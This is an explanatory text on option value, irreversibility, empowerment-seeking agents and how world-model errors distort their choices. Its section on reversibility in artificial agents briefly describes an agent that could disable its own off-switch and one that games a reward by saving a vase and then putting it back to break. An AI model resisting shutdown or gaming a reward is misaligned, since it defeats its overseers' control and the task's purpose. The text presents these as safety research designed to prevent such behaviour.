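The prospect of learning more tends to favour the more flexible choice. This tendency is called the *irreversibility effect*. Arrow, Fisher and Henry established it for all-or-nothing decisions and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount developed. The effect can fail in other cases, and in 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a condition that helps explain when.

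Let x be the share of the land that the owner develops now, and let ξ be the probability she gives, when she makes her second decision, to the wild land being worth 10. From the second period she then expects

$$J(x,\xi) = 4x + (1-x)\max(10\xi,4)$$

The slope of J with respect to x is min(0, 4 − 10ξ), which is how much second-period value changes per unit of extra development now. Without learning, ξ stays at 1/2 and the slope is −1. With learning, ξ becomes 0 or 1 and the slope is 0 or −6, an average of −3. Each unit of development also adds 2 in the first period, so the total effect per unit is +1 without learning and −1 with it.

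Better information spreads the owner's possible later beliefs further apart. If the slope is a concave function of those beliefs, as here, spreading them lowers its average. Epstein proved that in this case better information never leads to more development now. If the slope is convex, better information never leads to less.

The slope may be neither concave nor convex if the agent can undo a step at a cost. Suppose the owner can restore developed land at a cost of 1, and developing pays only 0.75 in the first period.

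| | Developing now | Preserving now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.75 + 4 = 4.75 | 5 | Preserve |
| Full learning | 0.75 + ½ · 9 + ½ · 4 = 7.25 | 7 | Develop |

Here the prospect of learning leads her to develop. If she developed without learning, she would lose 1 in the second period, either by paying for restoration or by keeping developed land worth 4 instead of wild land worth 5 on average. With learning, she pays for restoration only in the half of cases where the wild land proves valuable. Mäler proves a related result for decisions about how much to develop when each unit costs a fixed amount to restore. More information increases development if the initial amount is small and reduces it if the amount is large. He suggests this may explain why serious scholars disagree about whether uncertainty over climate change is a reason to cut emissions more or less now.

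Attitudes to risk can also matter. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reviews a condition that Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich published in 2000. In one class of models, the condition implies that a sufficiently risk-averse agent uses more of a resource now when it expects to learn more. Such an agent limits its use partly to guard against bad surprises, and it has less need to do so if it will learn of them in time to adjust.

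Epstein himself argued that the effect fails whenever the first choice directly changes what the second is worth. His example is a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price makes the firm buy fewer machines. If they can't, it may buy more, because without machines it could do little to take advantage of a high price.

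Narain and colleagues defend the effect against most of these objections. They define it as a move toward the point of greatest flexibility, and argue that the firm then conforms to it, because having the fewest machines does not necessarily give the firm the most flexibility. They also argue that the condition of Gollier and his co-authors, and an earlier one by Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont, are sufficient for the effect but not necessary. Freixas and Laffont had supported theirs with a numerical example in which benefits rise and fall like a wave and the effect fails. When Narain and colleagues replaced part of the wave with a straight line, the effect returned even though the condition still failed.

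They accept two violations as real but consider them special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect can fail when an agent is reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another, and shows that it holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. Steps that an agent can undo only with some loss are common, so they seem harder to dismiss as special cases. An agent that knows it will learn more should therefore calculate the value of each choice with that learning included, as in the table, rather than assume that waiting is better.

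### Options for purposes nobody has foreseen

The landowner at least knew what she might find out. An agent may also know that its world model is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Kreps offers a way to describe such an agent through its choices among *menus*, sets of options from which it will pick one later. For a person whose choices satisfy his axioms, the value of a menu x is

$$V(x) = \sum_{s \in S} \max_{b \in x} U(b,s)$$

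Each *subjective state* s is one way a person's preferences might turn out, and U(b,s) is what option b would be worth to her in that state. The value of a menu is the sum, over all states, of the value of its best item in each state. The theorem derives the states from how she ranks menus, so nobody has to list them in advance. For example, if she prefers a menu of fish and steak to a menu with only one of them, she acts as if she might want either.

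The formula also gives the right value for the preserved land. There are two states, each with probability one half. Multiplied by this probability, the payoff from wild land is 5 in one state and 0 in the other, and the payoff from development is 2 in both. The best option therefore contributes 5 in the first state and 2 in the second, which add up to 7, the value of preserving with learning. The person in Kreps's model always expects to know her preferences by the time she chooses. POWER has the same form, with random goals in place of subjective states.

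One difficulty is that different sets of states can explain the same choices. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) consider someone who follows Pattanaik and Xu's rule of counting options, and so always prefers the longer menu. With three dishes, two sets of states produce this ranking. The table gives each dish's value in the three states of each set.

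| Dish | First set of states | Second set of states |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Steak | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Soup | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 under the first set of states, and 3, 5 and 6 under the second. Both sets rank the menus in the same order, so we cannot tell from the person's choices among these menus which states she has in mind. We therefore cannot measure how uncertain she is about the future by counting her states.

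Dekel and his co-authors solve this by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu offers fish or a coin toss between steak and soup, and someone adds a coin toss between fish and steak. Under the first set of states, the menu is still worth 5. Under the second, its value rises from 4.5 to 5 because the new lottery is the best item in the second state, so the two sets now predict different choices. The researchers prove that the set of states is essentially unique if preferences in every state follow expected-utility theory. Such a representation requires little more than indifference to whether one may also randomise among the items on a menu. A person who is more uncertain, as the researchers define it, then has a larger set of states.

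They also drop Kreps's assumption that a larger menu is never worse. Someone who wants to eat healthily may prefer a menu without a sweet snack because she expects the snack to tempt her. In their formula, some states can count against a menu, so adding an option can lower the menu's value, which can't happen when value is measured by counting options.

Even a unique set of states does not show how likely the person thinks each one is, because doubling a state's probability has the same effect on V as doubling the value of everything in it. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) therefore lets the choice among menus also depend on outside information, to separate beliefs from tastes.

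### Unforeseen contingencies or uncertain tastes

Researchers disagree about whether this describes someone who knows that her model is incomplete or only someone unsure of her tastes. In 1992, Kreps reinterpreted his theory as a theory of *unforeseen contingencies*, events that a person does not think of when she decides. Nehring's *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (1999) likewise treats a person's uncertainty about her future preferences as reflecting her expectation that there are contingencies she has not foreseen.

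Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, explain that an unforeseen event is different from one with probability zero. Telling a person that an event might or might not happen gives her no reason to change her mind if she has already considered it and ruled it out, but it can change her decision if she has never thought of it. A standard world model cannot represent this difference, because it contains only the states that the agent has already distinguished. The three economists had proved that such models rule out real unawareness, since they use a single list of states for both the world and the agent's picture of it.

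In one of their examples, a person can buy an umbrella, save her money or invest it in Haiti, and thinks only about whether it will rain. The investment returns 10, or −100 if there is a revolution. Ignoring the possibility of revolution would, in many settings, amount to giving it a probability of zero. The economist Paolo Ghirardato proposed instead treating the investment as having a set of possible results, and scoring it by a weighted average of the worst and the best. If there is a 50 per cent chance of rain, the umbrella is worth 5.5 on average and saving is worth 4. She would then invest only if she put less than about 4 per cent of the weight on the worst result. But Ghirardato's method takes the set of results as given, so she must already know that she could lose 100.

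In Kreps's approach, she doesn't have to foresee the revolution, only that she may later want her money back for some reason. In their 2001 paper, Dekel and colleagues leave open whether someone who foresees everything she might want still faces anything truly unforeseen. They also noted in their 1998 survey that nobody had yet found a choice that reveals unforeseen contingencies and that the standard theory cannot explain. For example, someone who judged each menu by its worst subjective state would choose just like someone averse to unknown probabilities.

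Based on choices alone, then, the representation captures uncertain tastes. It is compatible with unforeseen contingencies but does not establish them. The menus also contain only options the agent already knows, so the theory can give the agent a reason to keep a known option for an unknown purpose, but not to look for new options.

Unknown purposes are also hard to weigh. Suppose the landowner is sure that every use she can think of for the wild land is worthless, but she adds one state in which it has a use that she can't yet imagine and would recognise in time. If that use is worth 50 and its probability is 1/10, preserving is worth 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6, more than the 6 from developing. If the probability is 1/100, preserving is worth only about 4.5, so her choice depends on a probability for which she has almost no evidence.

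### Reversibility in artificial agents

Designers of artificial agents have mostly avoided such estimates by penalising lost options directly. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *relative reachability*, which compares the agent's present state s with a baseline state s′, such as the one that would have resulted if it had done nothing:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

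Here R(s;y) measures how easily the agent can get from s to y, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it is already there, and |𝒮| is the number of states. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability. It grows with the damage, so an agent that has to break one vase still has a reason to spare the next. A penalty that only recorded whether the agent could return to the baseline would already be at its maximum once the first vase broke.

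The land has two possible states, wild and developed. If one ignores how long a change takes, developing has a penalty of 1/2 because it makes one of the two states unreachable. An agent that multiplies this penalty by a weight w and subtracts it once values developing at 6 − w/2. If it ignores learning, it values preserving at 5, so it preserves when w is above 2. The weighted penalty works like Fisher and Hanemann's tax on development, but its size does not depend on what the agent expects to learn. When w = 4, the weighted penalty equals the quasi-option value of 2, and the agent chooses correctly if information is coming. If no information is coming, the same penalty makes the agent preserve the land, which is worth 5, when developing it is worth 6.

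An agent's behavior also depends on the baseline it compares the present with. If the baseline is its starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make, such as eating sushi from a conveyor belt. If the baseline is a world in which it had never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. For example, an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks could collect the reward and then put the vase back to break. Krakovna and her colleagues therefore recommended comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

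*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020, replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, Q_i(s,a) is how much the agent could achieve after action a, and the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

where ∅ means doing nothing. Because of the absolute value, the agent pays for gaining ability as well as for losing it. An agent that disables its own off-switch may lose no reachable state, so a penalty on losses alone need not stop it, whereas this one can. The method thus discourages an agent from increasing its own options, which is the opposite of what maximising empowerment does.

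Both penalties require an estimate of what the agent can still reach, which comes from its world model or from learned values. If the agent wrongly believes that it can mend a broken vase, relative reachability gives little or no penalty for breaking it. The landowner who valued developing at 9 made the same mistake.

Other researchers have tried to train agents to learn reversibility from experience. In *Leave No Trace*, by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues (2017), a robot learns a second policy for returning to its starting position. If the estimated value of this policy falls too low, the robot stops what it is doing and goes back while it still can. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues instead trained a classifier to judge which of two observations from the same run came first. If the order is easy to predict, as with a whole glass and its fragments,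 the change is probably irreversible. The classifier can do no better than chance on two positions in a room, because they can occur in either order. An agent can then avoid or penalise actions that lead to changes with a predictable order. Their tests included Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there.

The classifier learns only from what happened in its data, so it can mistake a reversible action for an irreversible one. If a robot always unlocks a door in the morning and never locks it again, the order is perfectly predictable, although the robot could turn the key back at any time. Data from more varied behaviour would correct this error, but gathering it is risky when some of the untried actions are irreversible. For those actions, an agent may do better to ask a person for confirmation first.

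## How errors in the model change the choice

At the fork in the corridor, the agent went right because it correctly believed that the hall on the right had eight exits and the room on the left only four. Now suppose that six of the hall's exits are only painted on the wall, but the agent still believes all eight are real. It still expects 3 bits on the right and 2 on the left, so it goes right and gets 1 bit, when going left would have given it 2.

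A *model error* is a difference between an agent's world model and what is true of the world. *Regret* is the true freedom the agent loses by acting on a wrong model instead of a correct one. Here, the regret is 1 bit. A smaller error of the same kind would have caused no regret. If the hall really had five exits (2.32 bits), the agent would still have overrated it, but going right would have been the correct choice.

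*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which is calculated from the true transition probabilities, from subjective empowerment, which is calculated from the agent's beliefs about them. The hall with the painted exits has 1 bit of objective empowerment and 3 bits of subjective empowerment.

### Four kinds of error

In each row of the table, the agent believes what it believed at the original fork, goes right, and is wrong about one thing.

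| Kind of error | What is true | Bits on the left | Bits on the right | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong next state | The right branch leads to a closet with one exit | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Options that do not exist | Six of the hall's eight exits are painted on | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Options overlooked | The room has twelve more exits behind a curtain | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong reliability | Each of the hall's exits works half the time and otherwise leads to one of the eight places at random | 2 | 0.78 | 1.22 |

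The closet example is an error in the prediction M(s'|s,a), and the other three are errors in the score F_M. The errors also differ in how easily the agent can discover them. It notices the closet as soon as it arrives, and it discovers a painted exit when it tries the handle. It has to use the unreliable exits several times to find out that they are unreliable. It never learns about the curtain because it doesn't go left.

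An agent can overlook options even if its world model contains them. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), an agent that maximised empowerment in a simulated world with food looked only five steps ahead. It did not systematically evaluate distant alternatives and explored only locally.

Sampling has a similar effect. Salge and colleagues' block-world agent tried 1,000 random sequences per state. They also tested the method on made-up states with ten reachable outcomes each, worth 3.32 bits. If all ten outcomes are equally likely, 50 random sequences find nearly all of them. If one outcome follows 91 per cent of sequences and each of the others follows 1 per cent, their formula predicts that 100 sequences will find about 6.7 outcomes, or 2.7 bits. They consider this bias partly useful because an outcome the agent can reach in many ways is harder to lose.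 The randomness also helps an agent leave a place whose neighbours all look slightly worse.

A third way to overlook options is to score a state as if the agent would act at random there. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) describes a state with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one outcome and the last leads to another. The agent can reliably choose either outcome, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If it picked all 100 actions equally often, its actions would carry only 0.08 bits of information about the outcome.

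### When an error matters

Let V(a) be the true expected freedom after action a, and V̂(a) the agent's estimate of it. The agent chooses â, the action with the highest estimate, while a* is the action that is truly best. The regret is then

$$V(a^*)-V(\hat a)=\big[\hat V(\hat a)-V(\hat a)\big]+\big[V(a^*)-\hat V(a^*)\big]-\big[\hat V(\hat a)-\hat V(a^*)\big]$$

The first bracket is the amount by which the agent overrates its choice, and the second is the amount by which it underrates the best action. The third is the estimated lead of its choice over the best action, which cannot be negative. With the painted exits, the agent overrates the hall by 2 bits, estimates the room correctly and puts the hall ahead by 1 bit, so its regret is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 bit.

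If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the first two brackets are at most ε each, and the third can only lower the total. Therefore

$$V(a^*)-V(\hat a)\le 2\varepsilon$$

The regret can be as large as twice the error in each estimate. If the agent underrates a room worth 2 bits by half a bit and overrates a hall worth 1 bit by the same amount, both score 1.5 bits. The agent may then choose the hall and lose 1 bit.

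An agent can also use ε to check a choice. If the chosen action's estimated lead over every other action is at least L, its true lead is at least L − 2ε, so a choice with an estimated lead above 2ε is certainly correct. At the original fork the lead was 1 bit, so an agent could be sure of its choice if it knew its estimates were within 0.4 bits of the true values, but not if it knew only that they were within 0.6 bits.

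Some large errors don't change the agent's choice. If all exits are reliable, an agent that overlooks half the exits from every state underrates each state by exactly 1 bit, so its ranking stays the same. An agent can also underrate an action and still choose it.

Errors in the predicted probabilities of the next states affect V̂ in proportion to how much the scores of those states differ. If the model assigns a share δ of the probability to the wrong states, and scores range from 0 to F_max, the expected freedom is off by at most δF_max. Anna gave herself a 90 per cent chance of parking. If the true chance were 50 per cent, her estimate for driving would be 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 bits too high. She estimated that driving led cycling by only 0.7 bits, so she would lose 0.5 bits of expected freedom by taking the car.

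### Errors where options are few

If an agent has k exits and one turns out not to exist, it loses

$$\log_2 k-\log_2(k-1)$$

bits. That is 1 bit when there were two exits, 0.42 when there were four and about 0.015 when there were a hundred. The same holds for an exit that the agent overlooks. An agent that scores states in bits therefore needs its most accurate knowledge about the places with the fewest ways out. For an agent that simply counts exits, a missing one matters equally everywhere.

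Mistakes of the same size about reliability can also have different effects. If the agent believes that a light switch never fails, but it does the opposite one time in a hundred, the agent overrates the switch by 0.08 bits. If the agent believes the failure rate is 49 per cent and it is actually 50 per cent, the error is only 0.0003 bits. The most harmful mistakes about reliability therefore tend to concern things the agent believes are almost perfectly reliable.

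Jung and colleagues found a case where the agent had few options. Their simulated rider kept a bicycle upright by maximising its empowerment over three steps, using the true physics as its model. A fallen bicycle scores 0, since nothing the rider does then makes a difference. Starting upright, the rider recovered when the bicycle was tipping at 20 degrees per second to one side, but fell when it was tipping equally fast to the other. Jung and colleagues traced the fall to estimating the score from 200 random samples for each action sequence. With more samples, the rider recovered on both sides. Both starts were close to the point where no rider could have saved the bicycle, so a small error in the score was enough to make it fall.

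### Errors over a longer horizon

The longer the horizon, the more likely the model is to get at least one step wrong. If an agent predicts each step correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it predicts a whole 15-step sequence correctly 74 per cent of the time and a 50-step sequence 36 per cent of the time.

Counting errors can add up in the same way. Suppose an agent believes that every place has three exits when it has two, and that each exit leads somewhere new. After one step it is off by 0.58 bits. After five steps it counts 243 places instead of 32 and is off by 2.9 bits.

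An error about an early step also affects the agent's count of everything beyond that step. A room might have one real exit, which leads to a single place, and one painted exit, behind which the agent's model contains a courtyard with 63 places. If the agent counts only exits, it overrates the room by 1 bit. If its horizon is long enough to include the courtyard, it counts 64 places instead of one and overrates the room by 6 bits. A longer horizon helped the agent at the fork by revealing the closets behind the hall's exits, but here it makes the agent's mistake worse.

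Errors can also matter less when the agent looks further ahead. In a closed maze, an agent whose model omits one doorway can often reach the same places by another route, so with a long enough horizon it counts the reachable places correctly.

Jung and colleagues used a shortcut that makes distant outcomes seem too certain. To look several steps ahead, their learning agent predicts one step, treats the average result as certain, and predicts the next step from there, so the final prediction includes only the last step's uncertainty. If the noise from each step simply adds up, the true variance after n steps is n times the variance the agent uses. When the outcomes are spread much more widely than the noise, this raises estimated empowerment by ½ log₂ n bits for each independent dimension, or about 0.8 bits for three steps. Jung and colleagues considered the error negligible over the three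 to five steps they used. An equal error in every state would not change how the states rank.

### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the action with the highest estimate also makes errors worse, because that estimate is likely to be too high. Suppose an agent has ten equally good actions and estimates the freedom after each with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The highest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the agent overrates the action it chooses by about 0.77 bits on average. With three actions it would overrate its choice by 0.42 bits, and with thirty by about 1 bit.

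Decision analysts call this effect the *optimiser's curse*, a name Smith and Winkler gave it in 2006. It weakens as the true values move apart, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) shows that it does so more slowly than first thought, because a mistake in their original simulation had made the effect look too small. The table gives their results for three options, in units of the standard deviation of the errors.

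| Distance between true values | Average overrating, 2006 | Average overrating, corrected | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

When all ten actions are equally good, the agent gets less than it expected but loses nothing by its choice, because no other action would have been better. The curse does harm when the agent compares uncertain actions with an option it knows well. Suppose the agent is in a place it knows is worth 2.5 bits, with ten unexplored exits that each lead to a place worth 2 bits. If its errors are the same as before, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one exit looks better than staying, in which case the agent leaves and loses half a bit.

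When the agent knows some actions better than others, it tends to choose the ones it knows least well. If ten actions are again equally good, but the standard deviation of the error is 0.1 bits for five of them and 1 bit for the rest, one of the five poorly known actions will have the highest estimate about 95 per cent of the time.

The score of a single state can have the same upward bias, because empowerment is a maximum over ways of acting. Suppose a lamp goes on and off at random, and an agent presses each of two buttons once. If it takes what happened as the rule, then half the time it concludes that one button turns the lamp on and the other turns it off, which would give it 1 bit of control. The other half of the time it concludes that it has no control. Its average estimate is half a bit, although the buttons do nothing. If the estimated probabilities are right on average but scatter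 around the truth, the capacity calculated from them is too high on average, because of the same convexity that made ignorance a disadvantage in the case of the unknown wiring. More presses reduce the bias, so it is largest in the states where the agent has tried its actions least.

### Errors that last

An agent that overestimates how many exits a hall has will go there, find only two and correct its model. If it can walk back, it has lost only time. If the door has locked behind it, as at the fork, the correction comes too late for it to reverse its choice. The landowner who wrongly believed she could restore her land would also discover her error only after building on it.

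But an agent stays away from a place it underrates, so it never makes the observation that would correct the error. This can happen even when it would lose almost nothing by visiting. Suppose an agent comes each day to a fork between a room worth 2 bits and a hall worth 3, and the doors don't lock. On its only visit to the hall, six of the eight exits happened to be closed for cleaning, so it believes the hall is worth 1 bit. It then goes to the room every day and loses a bit each time. If the cleaners had closed exits in the room instead, the agent would have gone to the hall, which is the right choice anyway.

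Salge and colleagues observe that an agent may conclude that a region is noisy when it has not explored the region well enough to predict it. Noise lowers empowerment, so the agent avoids the region, although exploring it would serve the agent better in the long run. Their observation is qualitative, and they say that little theory exists on how incomplete models affect empowerment.

Whether an agent overrates or underrates its control depends on how it fills the gaps in its knowledge. The agent that pressed each button once and trusted the result overrated its control. An agent that assumes every untried action is equally likely to lead anywhere underrates its control, because it predicts the same results for all of those actions. A place where it has tried nothing therefore scores 0 bits.

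*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) argues that an agent that learns an accurate causal model will necessarily increase its empowerment, and that increasing empowerment will make the model more accurate. The first claim is plausible if empowerment means what the agent can actually do, but the agent's subjective empowerment may fall, for example when it discovers that six apparent exits are painted on. The second claim does not hold for an agent that stays where it is because it already has good control there. *Active Inference* reports that an agent's empowerment rose as it explored, but that agent was minimising free energy, which already favours accurate beliefs. The result therefore does not show that seeking empowerment would have made it explore.

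### Freedom-seeking agents that learn their own models

Two sets of experiments test freedom-seeking directly, with agents that maximise empowerment while they learn how their world behaves. In the earlier set, Jung and colleagues, who say that previous work had assumed known transition probabilities, used an agent that controlled a pendulum hanging from a motor. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum in one movement, so the agent had to swing it back and forth first. With the true physics as its model, an agent that maximised empowerment over three steps swung the pendulum up and balanced it without being given that goal.

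The agent then used a learned model instead of the true physics. The model was built with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts a value together with its uncertainty, and was updated after every ten steps. The more uncertain an action's predicted result, the closer the agent moved that action's score to the highest possible value, which was log₂ 125, or about 7 bits, for its 125 action sequences. This gave the agent a reason to try unfamiliar actions, so an action would not keep too low a score merely because the agent had never tried it.

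The agent reached the upright position after about 250 steps, within its first episode, and settled into steady behaviour after three episodes of 500 steps. Jung and colleagues compared it with RMAX, an established algorithm that also learns a model but had the explicit goal of reaching the upright position quickly. RMAX needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely the researchers divided its world into cells. Once it had learned, RMAX did somewhat better than the empowerment agent on the measure RMAX was optimising.

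Much of the difference in speed probably comes from the models. Gaussian processes generalise from a few observations to similar states, whereas RMAX had to visit nearly every cell and learn where its goal was. The pendulum is also a favourable case, because the most empowered state happens to be the one an engineer would choose. Jung and colleagues point out that the agent would fail if the task were to hold the pendulum at a slant. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can seek empowerment successfully while still learning its model, when the world is smooth and has two variables and the agent has a built-in reason to explore.

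Without such a reason, the result can be very different. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, placed agents in the corner of a grid with walls, slippery ice and lava that ended the episode. Agents could reach the rest of the grid only through a narrow gap between walls and lava. The researchers compared empowerment with two forms of curiosity: *novelty*, which rewards rarely visited states, and *information gain*, which rewards observations that improve the model.

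One type of agent used a hand-built description of the world, consisting of the agent's position and the direction it faced. The other was based on Dreamer, a program that learns its own description from images. Both learned how their actions changed the state.

With the hand-built description, the agent that sought only empowerment stayed in its starting state for all 10,000 steps and never died. The agent that sought information gain discovered the most states but often slipped from the ice into the lava. An agent that added the two rewards explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death. With learned descriptions, the agent that sought only empowerment explored the whole of its corner room but did not get through the gap, even after a million steps. Combining the rewards helped here too, but less clearly.

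Either a wrong model or a short horizon could explain why the agent never left its starting state. The agent may have kept underrating unvisited states because its model began by treating every result of an untried action as equally likely, which gives those states 0 bits. But the agent with the hand-built description also counted empowerment over only one step, and its three actions were to go forward, turn left and turn right. On firm ground these lead to three different states, even in front of a wall, because staying put is also a distinct result. Every such position therefore has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so an agent with a perfect model would have had no reason to leave either. A test with a longer horizon would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

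The comparison between hand-built and learned descriptions is also confounded by other differences between the agents. The Dreamer agent saw only part of the grid and trained a hundred times as long. It also scored each state as if it acted at random there, because finding the maximum would have taken too much computation. In 2026, Ji and colleagues still listed how an agent's representation of the world interacts with its pursuit of empowerment as an open question.

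Mantiuk and colleagues also trained the Dreamer agents in four simpler kinds of grid and then tested them on new layouts with an external reward. Agents trained to seek novelty or information gain did better when the grids were predictable, and those trained to seek empowerment did better when walls or balls moved at random. In predictable grids, the empowerment agent settled in a "comfort zone" far from obstacles or near its starting point, which limited its learning. In random grids, it could not keep control by standing still, so it moved around constantly and learned more by seeing more of its world. In the harmless random grids, the information-gain agent kept watching the moving walls, which it could never learn to predict.

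### Evidence from other model-based agents

Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) provide a partial test in *Towards Empowerment Gain Through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They use empowerment to guide exploration, but judge the finished agent by the model it learns and its reward on set tasks. Their method first learns a dense model, in which any variable may affect any other, and then a causal model that keeps only the links the data support. During exploration, the agent looks for actions that have more empowerment under the causal model than under the dense one. The researchers use the new observations to correct the links, then train the agent on its tasks.

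An agent overlooks an option when its model misses a link from an action to an outcome, and it counts an option that does not exist when the model includes a false link. In the hardest of three simulated worlds of interacting objects, the method found 97 per cent of the true links, compared with 92 per cent for an earlier method that detects links in the same way. With a different way of detecting links, the share rose from 79 to 90 per cent. The share of reported links that were real fell from 97 to 96 per cent in the first comparison and rose from 92 to 97 per cent in the second. The method therefore improved most clearly by missing fewer true links. In the two simpler worlds, the first earlier method was already almost perfect.

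These results don't show that the search for control was responsible. Cao and colleagues left two entropy terms out of the exploration objective and maximised only the difference between the two models' predictions. An agent that goes where its models disagree will collect useful data whether or not it gains control. They also added a curiosity bonus during task training, and without it the agent earned about as much reward as the first of the earlier methods.

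A freedom-seeking agent might rely on being able to tell when its model is wrong. The last experiment concerns this assumption, though it involves no freedom objective. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of world model that Dreamer uses, trained on images from four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. A common way to estimate such a model's uncertainty is to train several predictors and measure how much they disagree. The researchers trained five and let the model predict 50 steps ahead without new observations. They then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the real ones.

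The errors grew over the 50 steps, but the disagreement among the five predictors did not. From familiar starting states, it stayed low throughout. From unfamiliar ones, it began high, as it should, then quickly fell to the same low level while the predictions remained wrong. Berger and colleagues propose that the predicted path drifts toward states that were common in training, where all five predictors agree. In unfamiliar situations, models that predict body positions directly tend instead to make erratic predictions, and their uncertainty estimates rise. The evidence for the drift comes mainly from two-dimensional pictures of the predicted paths, and the researchers present it as an observation rather than a firm finding. They measured the mismatch between error and disagreement on 500 predicted paths for each type of starting state and model.

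The models also predicted too much reward, probably because the states they drifted toward were ones where a trained agent does well. Their reward predictions were accurate when real observations corrected them after every step, so the problem lies in long predictions that the agent can't check. This drift could make a freedom-seeking agent either underestimate or overestimate its future freedom. If its predicted paths all drift to the same familiar region, it will count too few separate outcomes. But the model may also wrongly predict that a dangerous place leads safely back to familiar ground, and the agent would then overrate that place with full confidence. None of these four studies measured which effect is stronger.

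## Choosing when the model may be wrong

An agent usually knows that its world model is likely to contain some errors but not exactly where they are, so it can't simply correct them. It needs a way of choosing that doesn't depend too heavily on any one estimate. Suppose that at the fork in the corridor, the room on the left certainly has four exits (2 bits). The agent believes that the hall on the right has eight (3 bits), but six of them may be painted on, which would leave only two (1 bit). The doors lock behind the agent, so it can't go back if it chooses badly.

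### Soft maximisation

Under soft maximisation, an agent chooses better-rated actions more often without always choosing the top one. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose it for robots whose aim is to preserve people's power to reach their goals. If Q(s,a) is the estimated freedom after action a, in bits, the agent takes a with probability

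$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{2^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} 2^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

With β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the action it ranks highest. With β = 1 the room has a weight of 2² = 4 and the hall has a weight of 2³ = 8, so the agent chooses the hall with probability 2/3.

| β | Chance of taking the hall | Average bits if the hall has eight exits | Average bits if it has two |
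|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Strict maximisation | 1 | 3 | 1 |

With β = 1 the agent loses a third of a bit if its model is right and gains a third of a bit if the model is wrong. But if the agent knew the probability p that the hall has eight exits, it could do better. The hall would be worth 1 + 2p bits on average, so the agent should always take it when p is above 1/2 and never when p is below 1/2. Mixing two actions never gives a higher average than always taking the better one. Soft maximisation therefore makes sense only for an agent that has no reliable value of p.

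Heitzig and Potham defend it on such grounds. A low β makes the robot more likely to take actions that it rates as harmful, while a high β makes it more likely to take actions that seem good only because the model is wrong or the measure omits an important aspect of power. They don't derive a value for β, and two of their results about the robot's behaviour assume an infinite β.

Soft maximisation also weakens the optimiser's curse. In the earlier example with ten equally good actions, setting β = 1 reduces the average overrating from 0.77 bits to about 0.15 bits.

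The method works badly when there are many poor actions. If one door leads to a hall worth 3 bits and 24 doors lead to closets worth 0, an agent with β = 1 takes the good door only a quarter of the time. Small risks also add up. An agent beside lava might have 6 bits if it stays on firm ground and 0 if it steps into the lava. With β = 1, it has a 1/65 chance of stepping in on each move, and a 79 per cent chance of dying within 100 moves. With β = 2, the chance of dying within 100 moves falls to about 2 per cent, but the agent has less protection against errors in its estimates.

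### Pessimism over several models

Often several world models fit everything an agent has seen. A pessimistic agent rates each action by the model in which that action turns out worst. If 𝓜 is the set of models it considers plausible, it chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \sum_{s'} M(s'|s,a)\,F_M(s')$$

At the fork, the hall's worst case is 1 bit and the room's is 2, so the agent takes the room. This guarantees it 2 bits, but it loses 1 bit if the hall has all its exits. An agent that was 90 per cent sure of the eight exits and averaged over the models would value the hall at 2.8 bits and take it. The worst-case agent takes the room however unlikely the bad model is, as long as it is in the set, so its choice depends heavily on which models the designer includes.

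A pessimistic agent may never try anything new. Suppose that for every untried action, the set contains a model in which that action leads to a closet. Every untried action then scores 0 bits. As long as some familiar action scores higher, the agent never tries a new one, so it never rules those models out.

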